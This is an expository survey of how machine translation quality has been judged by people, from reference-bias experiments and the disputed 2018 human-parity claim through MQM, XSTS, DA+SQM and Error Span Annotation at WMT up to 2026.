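Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had found that the reference biases people's judgments. They used machine translations of 100 Chinese news sentences, each of which also had four professional English translations. Twenty native English speakers, in four groups of five, rated how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed, on a five-point scale from "none" to "all". Every group judged the same machine translations, but each used a different professional translation as the reference. Five more people, who knew both languages, compared the machine translations with the Chinese source.

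Raters agreed slightly less when they had different references:

| | Different references | Same reference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | .163 | .197 | .190 |
| Weighted kappa (plain distances) | .330 | .373 | .336 |
| Kappa, ignoring differences of one category | .597 | .662 | .643 |

Four groups of raters, each shown a different reference translation, gave the same machine translations average scores of 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. One translation, "But all this is beyond the control of you", averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference read "But all this is beyond your control", but only 2.0 in the group whose reference read "However, not everything is up to you to decide".

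Fomicheva and Specia concluded that raters strongly favour translations that make the same choices as the reference. But the second reference also differs in meaning, since it implies that some things *are* up to you. A rater who gives a low score may have compared the meanings correctly but been misled by a loose reference.

The average ratings give no evidence that raters favored translations worded like the reference. If they did, the groups whose references were closest to the machine translations should have given the highest averages. Fomicheva and Specia measured closeness with BLEU, an automatic metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The group with the highest average had the reference with the lowest BLEU score, .106, while the group with the lowest average had a reference scoring .165, close to the highest of the four, .168. Four groups are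 too few to rule out such a preference.

There are other reasons for caution:

- Harsh and lenient raters. Each reference had its own five raters, so some of the differences between groups may come from the people. If individual raters' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest and lowest of four such groups will typically differ by about 0.46 by chance. The actual difference was 0.76.
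- The significance test. Fomicheva and Specia sampled 20 pairs of raters with the same reference and 20 with different references, and repeated this 100 times. But 20 raters form only 40 pairs with the same reference and 150 with different ones. Sampling them repeatedly makes the average look more precise without adding any evidence, so the reported p-value below 0.01 is too optimistic.
- The choice of sentences. They picked sentences whose machine translations resembled some references much more than others. This makes an effect easier to find, but it is probably smaller in ordinary text.

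Ma and three colleagues, all of whom had argued for dropping fluency, published a fuller reply later in 2017, arguing that the earlier analysis contained errors. In their own test, which used the slider and filtered crowd workers, they found no significant evidence of reference bias. This result weakens the claim of a strong bias but doesn't rule out a small one.

Still, a loose or faulty reference can probably change a translation's score, as the example from Chinese suggests. Fomicheva and Specia didn't compare systems, so their experiment can't show whether this also changes the order of systems. A reference that lowers every system's score by ten points would leave the order the same, but one that happens to share a system's wording might change it.

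### Raters who read the source

Comparing translations with the source removes this problem and protects the results from errors in the reference. It also lets evaluators have a human translation rated as if it were another system's output, which they can't do fairly when raters use that same translation as the standard.

Raters who see the source text must be bilingual, which makes them harder to find. Even when workers needed only the target language, the 2016 trial had enough of them for just one translation direction out of English. Evaluators who show the source therefore depend more on researchers, translators and bilingual crowd workers, and have fewer people to replace those who fail quality control.

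FBK's *IWSLT 2017* (2017) records that the organisers of a speech translation competition tried direct assessment against the source and against a reference. They later judged the source-based ratings more reliable overall. In Fomicheva and Specia's smaller experiment, however, bilingual raters agreed with each other slightly less than raters who shared a reference. WMT used source-based ratings for English–Czech in 2018 (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, 2018).

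### Scores for whole documents

In a paper about scoring documents, Graham and colleagues proposed dropping the fluency rating. They wanted a better way to test quality estimation programs, which predict a translation's quality without using a reference translation.

WMT had tested such programs in 2016 by having a professional correct each sentence of a machine translation separately, then correct the whole document again. A document's score was the amount of editing in the first round plus 13 times the amount in the second. The organisers had chosen 13 to give the scores a suitable spread. Graham and colleagues used simulated data to show that other weights would have changed how the programs ranked.

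They suggested direct assessment instead. Crowd workers rated the adequacy of sentences from 62 documents translated from English into Spanish. The researchers averaged the ratings of each sentence, then averaged the sentence scores to get a score for each document. They ran the experiment twice, with an average of 107 usable ratings per document in one run and 124 in the other. The two sets of document scores had a correlation of .901.

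Each run of direct assessment cost $109 on average, while a professional post-editor estimated $1,422 to $2,728 for the same texts. Graham and colleagues describe post-editing as 10 to 20 times as expensive, although these figures give a ratio of 13 to 25. The low cost of direct assessment again depended on paying crowd workers less than a cent per rating.

A correlation of .901 shows that the scores are reliable, but the workers judged single sentences, each next to its reference, and never read a whole document. Graham and colleagues pointed out that the professional who wrote the reference had seen the whole source document, so each reference sentence should contain what a faithful translation needs. The reference can help when a pronoun depends on an earlier sentence, for example, but not when a system calls the same company by two different names, because each sentence may look fine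 by itself.

### The claim of human parity

In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* defines parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine translations and for human translations of the same texts.

The evidence came from direct assessment with one adequacy question. Bilingual crowd workers compared each translation with the Chinese source, one sentence at a time and in random order. The system's translations scored about as well as those by professionals Microsoft had hired.

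Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, describe two attempts to check the result, which both found that the human translations were better. Läubli had carried out one of them in 2018 with Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk. They asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's machine translation and the human one. Some raters judged adequacy, with the source on the screen, and others judged fluency from the English alone. They saw either single sentences or whole documents:

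| Question | Text | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Human share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% | 46% |
| Adequacy | Documents | 37% | 11% | 52% | 58% |
| Fluency | Sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% | 62% |
| Fluency | Documents | 22% | 29% | 50% | 69% |

The preference for the human translation was significant in every row except the first, which is the closest to Microsoft's evaluation.

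### Question, context or rater?

Läubli and his colleagues stressed the effect of context. When raters judged adequacy, seeing whole documents instead of single sentences raised the human translation's share of preferences by about 13 percentage points. Fischer and Läubli pointed to inconsistent names, which raters can't notice when sentences appear in random order.

But the question mattered at least as much as the context. For single sentences, asking about fluency instead of adequacy raised the human share by 16 points. The machine's sentences conveyed the meaning about as well as the human ones, but their English was worse. A fluency question like the one WMT had just dropped could have shown this.

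A rough calculation suggests neither change is likely to be due to chance. Each row of the table comes from about 200 comparisons. If these were independent, a difference of 16 points would have a p-value of about .002, and one of 13 points about .013. The eight-point effect of context on fluency would have a p-value of about .16, so it may be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger in all three cases because several raters judged the same texts.

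When professional translators judged single sentences for adequacy, they chose the machine translation slightly more often than the human one, so hiring professionals doesn't by itself explain the reversal. Switching from slider scores to a choice between two translations doesn't seem to explain it either, since the first row also includes that switch.

The other check, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018), compared professional translators with other bilingual people as raters. The professionals agreed with each other more and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations. Fischer and Läubli cite this study as evidence that professionals prefer the human translation even for isolated sentences. But the raters could also see the surrounding sentences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

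### Sentences that had been translated before

Toral and colleagues also found a problem with the texts. About half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the test came from English news articles. A person had translated these into Chinese for WMT, and Microsoft's system then translated them back into English.

Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to follow the wording of its source, so it is often easier for a machine to translate back. Toral and colleagues found that raters significantly preferred the human translations of sentences originally written in Chinese, but had no significant preference between human and machine translations when the Chinese had itself been translated from English. The claim of parity therefore depended partly on texts that someone who wants to read Chinese news would not give to the system. WMT stopped including such texts in its main news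 tests in 2019.

In 2020, Yvette Graham, Barry Haddow and Philipp Koehn recommended leaving out sentences that were already translations, and warned that a finding of parity may just mean that the test was too small. A small test has low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. Evaluators looking for a better system therefore have a reason to collect enough ratings, but if "no significant difference" counts as success, a small test makes success more likely.

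The first row of the table has 189 comparisons without ties. Suppose people really preferred the human translation in 55% of such comparisons. A test of this size would detect that preference only about 28% of the time, and evaluators would need about 780 comparisons to detect it 80% of the time. The professionals showed no significant preference when they judged single sentences for adequacy, but with so few comparisons, that result isn't good evidence that the two translations were equally adequate.

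Fischer and Läubli avoided adequacy and fluency ratings in their own study. They mixed human and machine translations of insurance documents and told ten professional translators that all the text was machine-translated. The translators then corrected it:

| Translation from German into | Human segments edited | Machine segments edited |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 25% |
| French | 28% | 38% |
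| Italian | 27% | 20% |

The human translations needed significantly fewer corrections in English and French, but the difference in Italian was not significant. Mixing human and machine translations may have added some corrections, because a term could change from one segment to the next even if each translator had been consistent. Unlike Microsoft's general news system, these systems were also trained on the company's own texts and terminology, so the results are weak evidence about Chinese news translation.

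## 2021 to 2023: professional raters and more closely defined scales

The dispute over Microsoft's claim left it unclear how much WMT's own results depended on who rated the translations and what the raters were asked to do. To find out, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings of news translations from WMT 2020 for *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They used 1,418 segments from 130 English documents translated into German, and 2,000 segments from 155 Chinese documents translated into English. Each text had ten translations. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

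There were three kinds of new ratings. Crowd workers who had passed a proficiency test scored each segment from 0 to 6 on a scale called SQM (Scalar Quality Metric), and professional translators used the same scale. Other professionals used MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which raters mark errors and a formula turns the marks into a score.

| Method | Raters | Number of raters | Ratings per segment | Compared with |
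|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT slider, German | Researchers and translators | 115 | 0.47 | Source |
| WMT slider, English | Crowd workers | 219 | 0.86 | Reference |
| Crowd SQM, German | Crowd workers | 276 | 3 | Source |
| Crowd SQM, English | Crowd workers | 70 | 1 | Source |
| Professional SQM, each language | Translators | 6 | 3 | Source |
| MQM, each language | Other translators | 6 | 3 | Source |

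All these raters saw some context. According to Knowles and Lo, WMT had presented sentences in document order since 2019 in response to criticism of the parity claim.

### From marked errors to a score

An MQM rater highlights each error and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Major errors are real mistakes of translation or grammar, minor errors are smaller imperfections, and neutral ones are matters of taste. Freitag and colleagues then assigned points:

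| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Whole segment too garbled to separate the errors | 25 |

Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

Suppose a system translates the pharmacy notice as "The pharmacy opens today, at the six o'clock." A rater marks "opens" as a major mistranslation (5), "the six o'clock" as a minor grammar error (1) and the comma as a minor punctuation error (0.1), for a total of 6.1. If two other raters' totals are 5.1 and 6, the segment's score is the average of the three, 5.73.

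The method also ranks the two flawed notices from the start. "The pharmacy opens at six today" has one major error and scores 5. "The pharmacy shuts itself today at the six o'clock" might have three minor errors and score 3. But a rater who considers "shuts itself" a major error would give the second notice 7, reversing the order. The rater still has to decide how much bad grammar matters, but now anyone can look up that decision.

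### Where the human translations came

These are the German translations' ranks under each method, with their MQM points:

| Translation | WMT slider | Crowd SQM | Professional SQM | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.75) |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 (0.91) |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 (1.41) |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 (2.02) |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 (2.25) |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 (2.33) |
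| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 (2.35) |
| VolcTrans | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 (2.45) |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 (2.48) |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 (2.99) |

For the English translations, WMT gave no score to Human A, probably because it was the reference:

| Translation | WMT slider | Crowd SQM | Professional SQM | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 (3.43) |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 (3.62) |
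| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 (5.03) |
| WeChat AI | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 (5.13) |
| Tencent | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 (5.19) |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 (5.20) |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 (5.34) |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 (5.41) |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 (5.48) |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 (5.85) |

The professionals placed every human translation above every machine translation, whichever method they used. The machine translation systems dated from 2020, before large language models took part in WMT, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

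### Was it the raters or the question?

Comparing crowd SQM with professional SQM comes closest to isolating the effect of the rater, especially for German, where both groups gave three ratings per segment. The two groups ranked the German translations similarly, with a rank correlation of .94 (calculated from the table), but differed much more in how far apart they scored them. Crowd workers gave Human A an average of 5.20 and the best machine translation 5.11, a gap of 0.09 points. Professionals gave them 4.90 and 3.95, a gap of 0.95 points.

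For English, the professionals' and crowd workers' rankings had a correlation of only about .34, and the crowd workers ranked five machine translations above Human B. However, the crowd workers gave one rating per segment instead of three, and their ten averages were all within 0.28 points of each other, so chance could easily have changed the order. The crowd workers' SQM ratings also cost about as much as the professionals'.

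Comparing professional SQM with MQM helps to show the effect of the question. Both used the same number of raters, the same number of ratings per segment and the same way of sharing out documents, but the raters were different people, and those who used MQM were trained in it. The German system rankings differ only in that eTranslation and Tencent swap places, and the English rankings are the same apart from a tie. Scores for individual segments agreed less, with a correlation of about .5. MQM cost three times as much, and Freitag and colleagues thought professional SQM would be sufficient for a campaign like WMT.

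WMT's slider ratings and the MQM ratings differed in the raters, the scale, the task and the number of ratings, and for translations into English also in the text that raters compared the translation with, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the results to diverge. Freitag and colleagues emphasise the weakness of crowd workers, whose ratings matched MQM less well than most automatic metrics did. But WMT's German raters were researchers and translators, and their ranking of the systems correlated less with MQM's (.43) than the ranking from crowd workers who used SQM (.90). A more likely cause is that WMT had fewer than one rating for every two segments and rated different documents for different systems.

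For English, WMT's ranking had a slightly negative correlation with MQM's, but only because of Human B. Among the eight machine translations alone, the correlation was about .36. WMT's raters may have marked Human B down for differing from the reference, but crowd workers who saw the source also ranked it only seventh.

Linguists produced Human P by rewording an existing German translation as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers ranked it low because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. That may be part of the reason, but professionals also scored it 0.58 points lower than Human A on SQM and found more errors of meaning in it, so the rewording probably made the translation somewhat worse.

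Freitag and colleagues didn't try MQM with crowd workers, so their results can't show whether marking errors would have made up for a lack of expertise. *IndicMT Eval* (2022), a project on translation into Indian languages, tried this in a pilot. Crowd workers' marks remained inconsistent even when they discussed their disagreements or when a fourth person combined the marks of three others. People with translation experience were more consistent.

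### Is MQM the truth?

Freitag and colleagues call MQM a "platinum standard" for judging other methods. They argue that anyone who scores a translation is implicitly adding up its errors, so a full list of the errors is enough to produce a score. But the list doesn't show how much each error should count, so the researchers had to choose the weights.

For each of several combinations of error weights, they drew 10,000 random samples of segments and counted how often all ten translations ranked in the same order as on the full test set. The weights they chose reproduced that order in 39% of samples for German and 28% for English. Counting major errors as 10 and minor punctuation errors as 0.5 did better for German, at 43%, but worse for English, at 19%.

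The researchers also chose the weights partly because the resulting order matched the one from professional SQM. This makes the close agreement between the two methods less impressive, and it means the supposedly better standard depended partly on the simpler one.

MQM raters also differ in strictness. For Chinese–English, the most lenient rater averaged 3.50 points per segment and the strictest 6.27. This difference of 2.77 is larger than the 2.42 between the best and worst translations, but it did little harm to the comparison of translations because each rater scored all ten translations of a document.

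Freitag and colleagues report higher agreement between raters for MQM than for professional SQM (.584 compared with .304 for German, and .412 compared with .169 for English). To make this comparison, they sorted MQM scores into seven bins. A segment with one minor error (1 point) and a segment with one major error (5 points) fall into the same bin, so raters who disagreed about an error's severity could count as agreeing. Other bin boundaries might have given MQM a smaller advantage.

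A stronger test is to repeat the whole procedure. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) hired other MQM experts to mark English–German translations that WMT had already evaluated with MQM in 2023. WMT's raters had found 3.37 errors per segment, and the new experts found 0.53. The two sets of segment scores correlated at only .189, slightly lower than the .209 between WMT's MQM scores and its ordinary slider ratings. When the new experts marked the same texts again two months later, only 29% of their errors overlapped with those they had marked the first time.

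Even so, the two MQM evaluations ranked 74 of 78 system pairs (94.9%) in the same order. MQM therefore seems a good standard for comparing systems, where averaging removes much of the noise, but a poor one for scoring individual sentences. In an earlier version of their paper, Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking requires about 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English, nearly two for every segment in that test set.

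MQM reintroduces the distinction between adequacy, which it calls accuracy, and fluency as categories of error. For the average machine translation into German, accuracy errors accounted for 1.49 of the 2.41 points lost, and fluency errors for 0.32. Ranking the systems by accuracy alone gave almost the same order as the full score. But a single score would have hidden that eTranslation ranked first among the machine systems for fluency and only fourth for accuracy.

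Fluency's share is small partly because raters had to record only the accuracy error when they found an equally severe fluency error in the same words. They also rated 1.8% of German fluency errors as major, compared with 24.2% of accuracy errors.

### A scale for meaning only

Even with professional raters, scores aren't comparable between languages, because different people rate each language. For the same reason, Koehn and Monz couldn't tell in 2006 whether German translations were really better than French ones. Researchers at Meta, including Koehn, returned to the problem in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*.

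They proposed a scale called XSTS (cross-lingual semantic textual similarity). Raters see a source sentence and a translation, without being told which is which, and judge how closely the meanings match:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Completely equivalent, including style and emphasis |
| 4 | Nearly equivalent, with small differences in expression |
| 3 | Mostly equivalent, but unimportant details may differ |
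| 2 | Some shared details, but important information is missing or different |
| 1 | Little in common |

A translation that reverses the meaning gets a 2 at most, even if only a few words are wrong. This rule resolves the question Denkowski and Lavie raised about a missing "not". The pharmacy notice with "opens" would get a 2, and the clumsy notice would get at least a 4.

The researchers left fluency out for three reasons. Many of their systems translated languages with little training data, where preserving the meaning was the more urgent problem. They also considered fluency more subjective, so including it would make ratings vary more. And many of their source texts were social media posts, which can be disfluent, and a translation shouldn't lose marks for reflecting that. The scale still doesn't measure meaning alone, because style affects the choice between 4 and 5.

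In a test on six languages, professional translators rated 250 posts in each direction. Agreement between three raters, measured with a version of kappa, averaged .55 for XSTS and .43 for what the paper calls direct assessment:

| | Direct assessment | XSTS |
|---|---|---|
| Into English | .34 | .43 |
| Out of English | .52 | .67 |

This "direct assessment" used a five-point scale, not a slider, and the test used a four-point version of XSTS because the researchers had merged the top two points. The kappas are therefore not strictly comparable, but according to the paper, a later study with all five points confirmed the findings.

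The advantage also varied widely across the 12 directions. XSTS had lower agreement in five of them, and its kappa for Indonesian was .12 into English but .99 out of English. A paired t-test on the 12 differences gives a p-value of about .23, so the average advantage could be due to chance.

Another version had raters compare English translations with an English reference. It had the highest agreement for translation into English, at .54, but was poor at distinguishing human translations from machine ones.

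The paper's other proposal was a calibration set: 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each a machine translation and its reference, with scores that earlier raters had agreed on. Everyone who rates translation into or out of English can read these pairs, whatever their other language. The adjustment is:

adjusted score = raw score + (agreed average for the set − raters' own average for the set)

If the agreed average is 3.0 and the raters' average is 3.2, the researchers subtract 0.2 from the raters' scores in the real task. Unlike ordinary z-scores, this method measures everyone's strictness on the same texts.

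The researchers tried the calibration method on 14 languages. Hindi–English had the highest raw score, 4.94, and Portuguese–English was fifth with 4.61, although the system had almost seven times as much training data for Portuguese. After calibration, Portuguese scored 4.65 and Hindi 4.64. Across both translation directions, the scores' correlation with BLEU rose from .80 to .85. These results justify only modest confidence in the method, since the researchers had no true scores to check against. The method also assumes that people are equally strict when comparing two English sentences and when comparing a translation with its source.

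### A slider with descriptions

WMT's organisers borrowed from SQM instead. In 2022, for translation out of English and between other languages, they kept the slider from 0 to 100 but added seven tick marks and descriptions of quality. They called the result DA+SQM. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) reproduces the descriptions, which cover every other mark:

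| Mark | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Completely consistent with the source and context | Correct |
| 4 | Most of it preserved | May have some mistakes |
| 2 | Some preserved, but significant parts missing | May be poor |
| 0 | Nearly all lost | Irrelevant |

Each description above 0 covers both adequacy and fluency, as if the two always rose and fell together. The clumsy pharmacy notice would get a 6 for meaning but perhaps a 2 for grammar, while the notice with "opens" would get a 6 for grammar but has a seriously wrong meaning. A rater has to give each notice a single score, so a score near 4 could mean that a text has the full meaning in bad English or most of the meaning in good English.

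Since 2017, WMT raters had used the slider to score only adequacy. The new descriptions made fluency part of the rating again, but didn't give it a separate score. They also gave "direct assessment" yet another meaning, so results from before and after 2022 measure different things.

The organisers reported that the descriptions had made scores more stable in preliminary internal tests, but raters still didn't agree closely. When all the raters for a language pair scored the same 100 segments in 2022, the median correlation between two raters ranged from .16 for English–Chinese to .49 for English–Czech.

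### The end of rating on Mechanical Turk

In 2022, WMT still used Mechanical Turk workers and reference translations to evaluate translation into English. Workers submitted about 510,000 ratings, but only 188,000 (37%) came from people who passed quality control. For Chinese–English, these ratings showed no significant difference between any of the 12 machine systems.

The following year, the organisers replaced this method with source-based DA+SQM for all languages (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)*). They wanted a single method and more professional raters. Dropping the reference may also have helped, since *IndicMT Eval* had found that showing one led raters to overlook some errors.

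Not all the new raters were professional translators. Microsoft supplied experienced bilingual raters for Chinese, German and Japanese, while Charles University's group for Czech included researchers and students. For Hebrew, Russian and Ukrainian paired with English, WMT used a paid crowd from the company Toloka. WMT couldn't collect enough good ratings for these pairs in time, and the organisers withheld the pairs' rankings from their report.

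They also stopped using z-scores, citing Knowles's warning that they can distort comparisons. Instead, they spread the systems evenly across raters and collected a shared calibration set for every language pair.

WMT evaluated two language pairs with both DA+SQM and MQM that year. For English–German, MQM ranked the human translation first, while DA+SQM ranked it sixth of 13, though not significantly below the leader. Without the human translation, the two rankings differ only by four swaps of adjacent systems. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the DA+SQM slider may be more sensitive to fluency and style, which accounted for 60% of the errors MQM raters marked in the human translation.

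For Chinese–English, however, both methods ranked the human translation low, at 14th of 16 with DA+SQM and 12th with MQM. The organisers concluded that this translation was worse than most of the machine translations. Professional raters had clearly preferred human translations in 2020, but that finding applied to certain translators and systems, and it no longer held everywhere a few years later.

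MQM separated the systems into more distinct groups, but it cost more and required trained experts. The organisers wondered how many MQM ratings the money spent on DA+SQM could have bought. WMT switched in 2024 to a method in which raters mark errors and then give a score on a slider, but DA+SQM's labelled slider stayed in use elsewhere. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) chose it because the newer method was still "quite new and unproven".

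## 2024 to 2026: errors are marked before a score is given

The method that WMT adopted in 2024 is called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Kocmi and colleagues designed it as a compromise between MQM, which needs trained experts, and a slider alone, which they considered too noisy. Raters see a whole document in one system's translation and do three things for each segment, which is a sentence or a paragraph:

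1. Highlight every error in the translation. The highlighting can be rough. If the translation leaves something out, the rater highlights a special "missing" tag at the end.
2. Choose a severity for each error. An error is minor if the style, grammar or choice of words could be better. It is major if it seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read or less usable.
3. Move a slider from 0 to 100. Descriptions at 0, 33, 66 and 100 mention both meaning and grammar, as DA+SQM's descriptions did.

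Raters don't sort the errors into categories, and no formula turns the marks into the score.

Before they start, raters have to complete a tutorial that tells them what to mark and where to put the slider. Four of its examples are translations of a German sentence meaning "The dog ran outside":

| Translation | What to mark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside. | Nothing | 100 |
| The dog walked outside. | "walked", minor | 80 |
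| The dog stayed inside. | "stayed inside", major | 20 |
| The walked outside. | The "missing" tag, major | 5 |

Another example is a German sentence that is technically correct but sounds unnatural. Raters should mark nothing and give it about 70.

The tutorial gives raters an idea of how much a wrong verb should lower the score. By its standards, "The pharmacy opens at six today" should score about 20. Unnatural language can also lower a translation's score by 30 points, even when no errors are marked.

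### A test on English–German translations

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 sets of English–German translations from WMT 2023, 12 by machines and one by people, using 207 segments from each. Eight bilingual raters used ESA, and ten translators from another company then repeated the work. Ten experienced MQM raters, who earned twice the hourly wage, marked the same texts with MQM.

The researchers compared all the results with the MQM scores that WMT had already collected. The last column shows Kendall's tau, a correlation based on whether two methods put pairs of segments in the same order:

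| Method | System pairs in the same order as WMT's MQM | Correlation of segment scores with WMT's MQM |
|---|---|---|
| ESA, slider score | 94.9% | .227 (first group), .250 (second group) |
| ESA, score calculated from the marks | 89.7% | .170 (first group), .236 (second group) |
| New MQM ratings | 94.9% | .189 |
| WMT's DA+SQM ratings | 88.5% | .209 |

ESA therefore ranked the systems as well as new MQM ratings did, without MQM experts. It agreed with WMT's MQM on five more of the 78 system pairs than DA+SQM did. This is modest evidence, because one or two misplaced systems can change the order of five pairs. None of the methods came close to reproducing WMT's scores for single segments.

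ESA was also more consistent than MQM. When the same raters scored the same texts again two months later, their two sets of scores correlated at .403 under ESA and .189 under MQM. Between different groups of raters, the correlations were .482 and .281, but this comparison favours ESA because both ESA groups used the same interface, while the two MQM groups used different tools and saw the translations in a different order.

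ESA raters agreed less with their own earlier scores than the two groups agreed with each other. People normally repeat their own judgments more closely than they match someone else's, so these correlations are probably rough.

The typical ESA rater needed 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. The researchers had no times for DA+SQM and didn't collect new DA+SQM ratings, so the study can't show whether ESA is more consistent than a slider alone or how much time the marking adds.

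### Does marking errors improve the score?

Kocmi and colleagues argue that raters score more accurately when they have just marked the errors and can still see them. They didn't test this directly by giving the same raters the same slider with and without the marking step. WMT's DA+SQM ratings came from different raters in an earlier campaign, so ESA's better ranking could be due to the marking, the tutorial or the raters.

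The marks seem to matter less than the close reading needed to make them. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score than the original 86% of the time but marked the damage only 56% of the time, so they must often have noticed a problem and lowered the score without marking it. This would also explain why the slider scores ranked the systems better than scores calculated from the marks.

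Segments with more errors still tended to get lower slider scores. The correlation was −.52 for the number of major errors and −.20 for the number of minor errors. The score calculated from the errors matched the slider score best when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one. This supports the 5 to 1 ratio that Freitag and colleagues had chosen for MQM, since ESA raters never saw that formula.

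The researchers checked how well a ranking based on a random part of the ratings matched the ranking based on all of them. The match averaged 94.5% for DA+SQM and 93.9% for ESA, so there is no sign that marking errors made the rankings stable with fewer ratings. Because the two methods had different raters, this doesn't show that the slider alone is better.

### ESA at WMT

WMT used ESA for nine of its 11 language pairs in 2024 and MQM for the other two. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters spent an average of 22 seconds per segment and gave most segments scores near 100. Each task of 100 segments included 12 with random words in them. If a rater didn't score these significantly lower than the originals, the organisers gave the task to someone else.

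With an average of 750 ratings per system, the results divided 114 systems into 59 clusters, which are groups of systems that significance tests can't cleanly separate from one another. A year earlier, DA+SQM had divided the same number of systems into only 37 clusters, with an average of 1,400 ratings per system.

The organisers warn that ESA may not explain all of the improvement, because they had changed much else. The new significance test compares two systems' scores on the same segment, so differences in segment difficulty no longer obscure differences between systems. The languages had also changed. Translation into Icelandic was new that year, and its 11 systems differed so much that they alone formed nine clusters.

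In 2025 WMT evaluated 16 language pairs with human raters, 14 of them with ESA. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report using a program to estimate how difficult each document would be to translate. To make the test harder, they kept the most difficult news, speech and social media texts. People then rated the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. Each segment received two ratings.

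The organisers also stopped planting damaged segments, a practice they considered expensive and unreliable. Instead, all the raters for a language pair completed one shared task, which provided the agreement figures below. The last column shows the difference between the best and worst average scores, calculated from the published results.

| Translation from English into | Raters | Seconds per segment | Correlation between raters | Gap between best and worst |
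|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 40 | .96 | 78 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 97 | .85 | 93 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 62 | .69 | 77 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 23 | .64 | 11 |
| Italian | 7 | 101 | .51 | 26 |
| Russian | 6 | 68 | .36 | 27 |
| Japanese | 40 | 89 | .28 | 21 |
| Chinese | 39 | 96 | .23 | 18 |
| Maasai | 4 | 57 | .17 | 9 |

These correlations probably depend more on the translations than on the method. Nine of the 19 translations into Egyptian Arabic averaged less than 4 points, and the organisers note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead. Raters can easily agree that a text is in the wrong variety of the language, but the raters for Japanese and Chinese had to agree about much smaller differences. Across the 12 language pairs with agreement figures, raters' scores tended to correlate more strongly where the gap between systems was larger (rank correlation of about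 .77).

Ukrainian is the main exception, with fairly high agreement despite a small gap. Its two raters spent only 0.3 seconds per source word reading both the source and the translation, marking the errors and choosing a score, so good agreement does not prove that raters worked carefully.

The raters' backgrounds varied, although the organisers describe them as professionals. Professional translators rated Estonian, while the Czech raters included researchers and students. For six languages, including Ukrainian and Maasai, WMT used paid crd workers from Toloka, selected for their performance on the platform. The Maasai raters gave even the human translation an average of 9.6 out of 100. The correlation between raters was .17, so it is hard to know whether the low score reflects a poor translation or unreliable ratings.

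Marking errors didn't always make raters attentive either. A researcher with translation experience checked the Serbian ratings and found that raters had left some invented words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as errors. When a system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, raters sometimes marked every word as an error, but their scores for these segments ranged from 10 to 90.

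The researcher also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages as "rewards", which ESA has no way to record. Fiction received the highest scores of any kind of text, and the organisers suspect a related problem there, since a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice.

For speech, WMT's raters watched a video of the original but read the translation. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), crowd workers listened to the translations instead, which is closer to how people use a spoken translation. Listeners can't see spelling or punctuation or glance back at an earlier word, so they may penalise different errors than readers do.

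### Several translations on one screen again

Graham and colleagues had shown raters one translation at a time because they expected a translation to lose points next to an excellent one. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, returned to showing several. Raters mark errors in each translation and score it from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and they can go back to correct earlier answers. The scores have new descriptions, which include the amount of editing a translation needs:

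| Score | Meaning | Naturalness | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | Complete | Perfect | Little or none |
| 65–80 | Nearly complete | Slightly awkward | Light |
| 45–60 | Main ideas, with noticeable errors or gaps | Uneven | Substantial |
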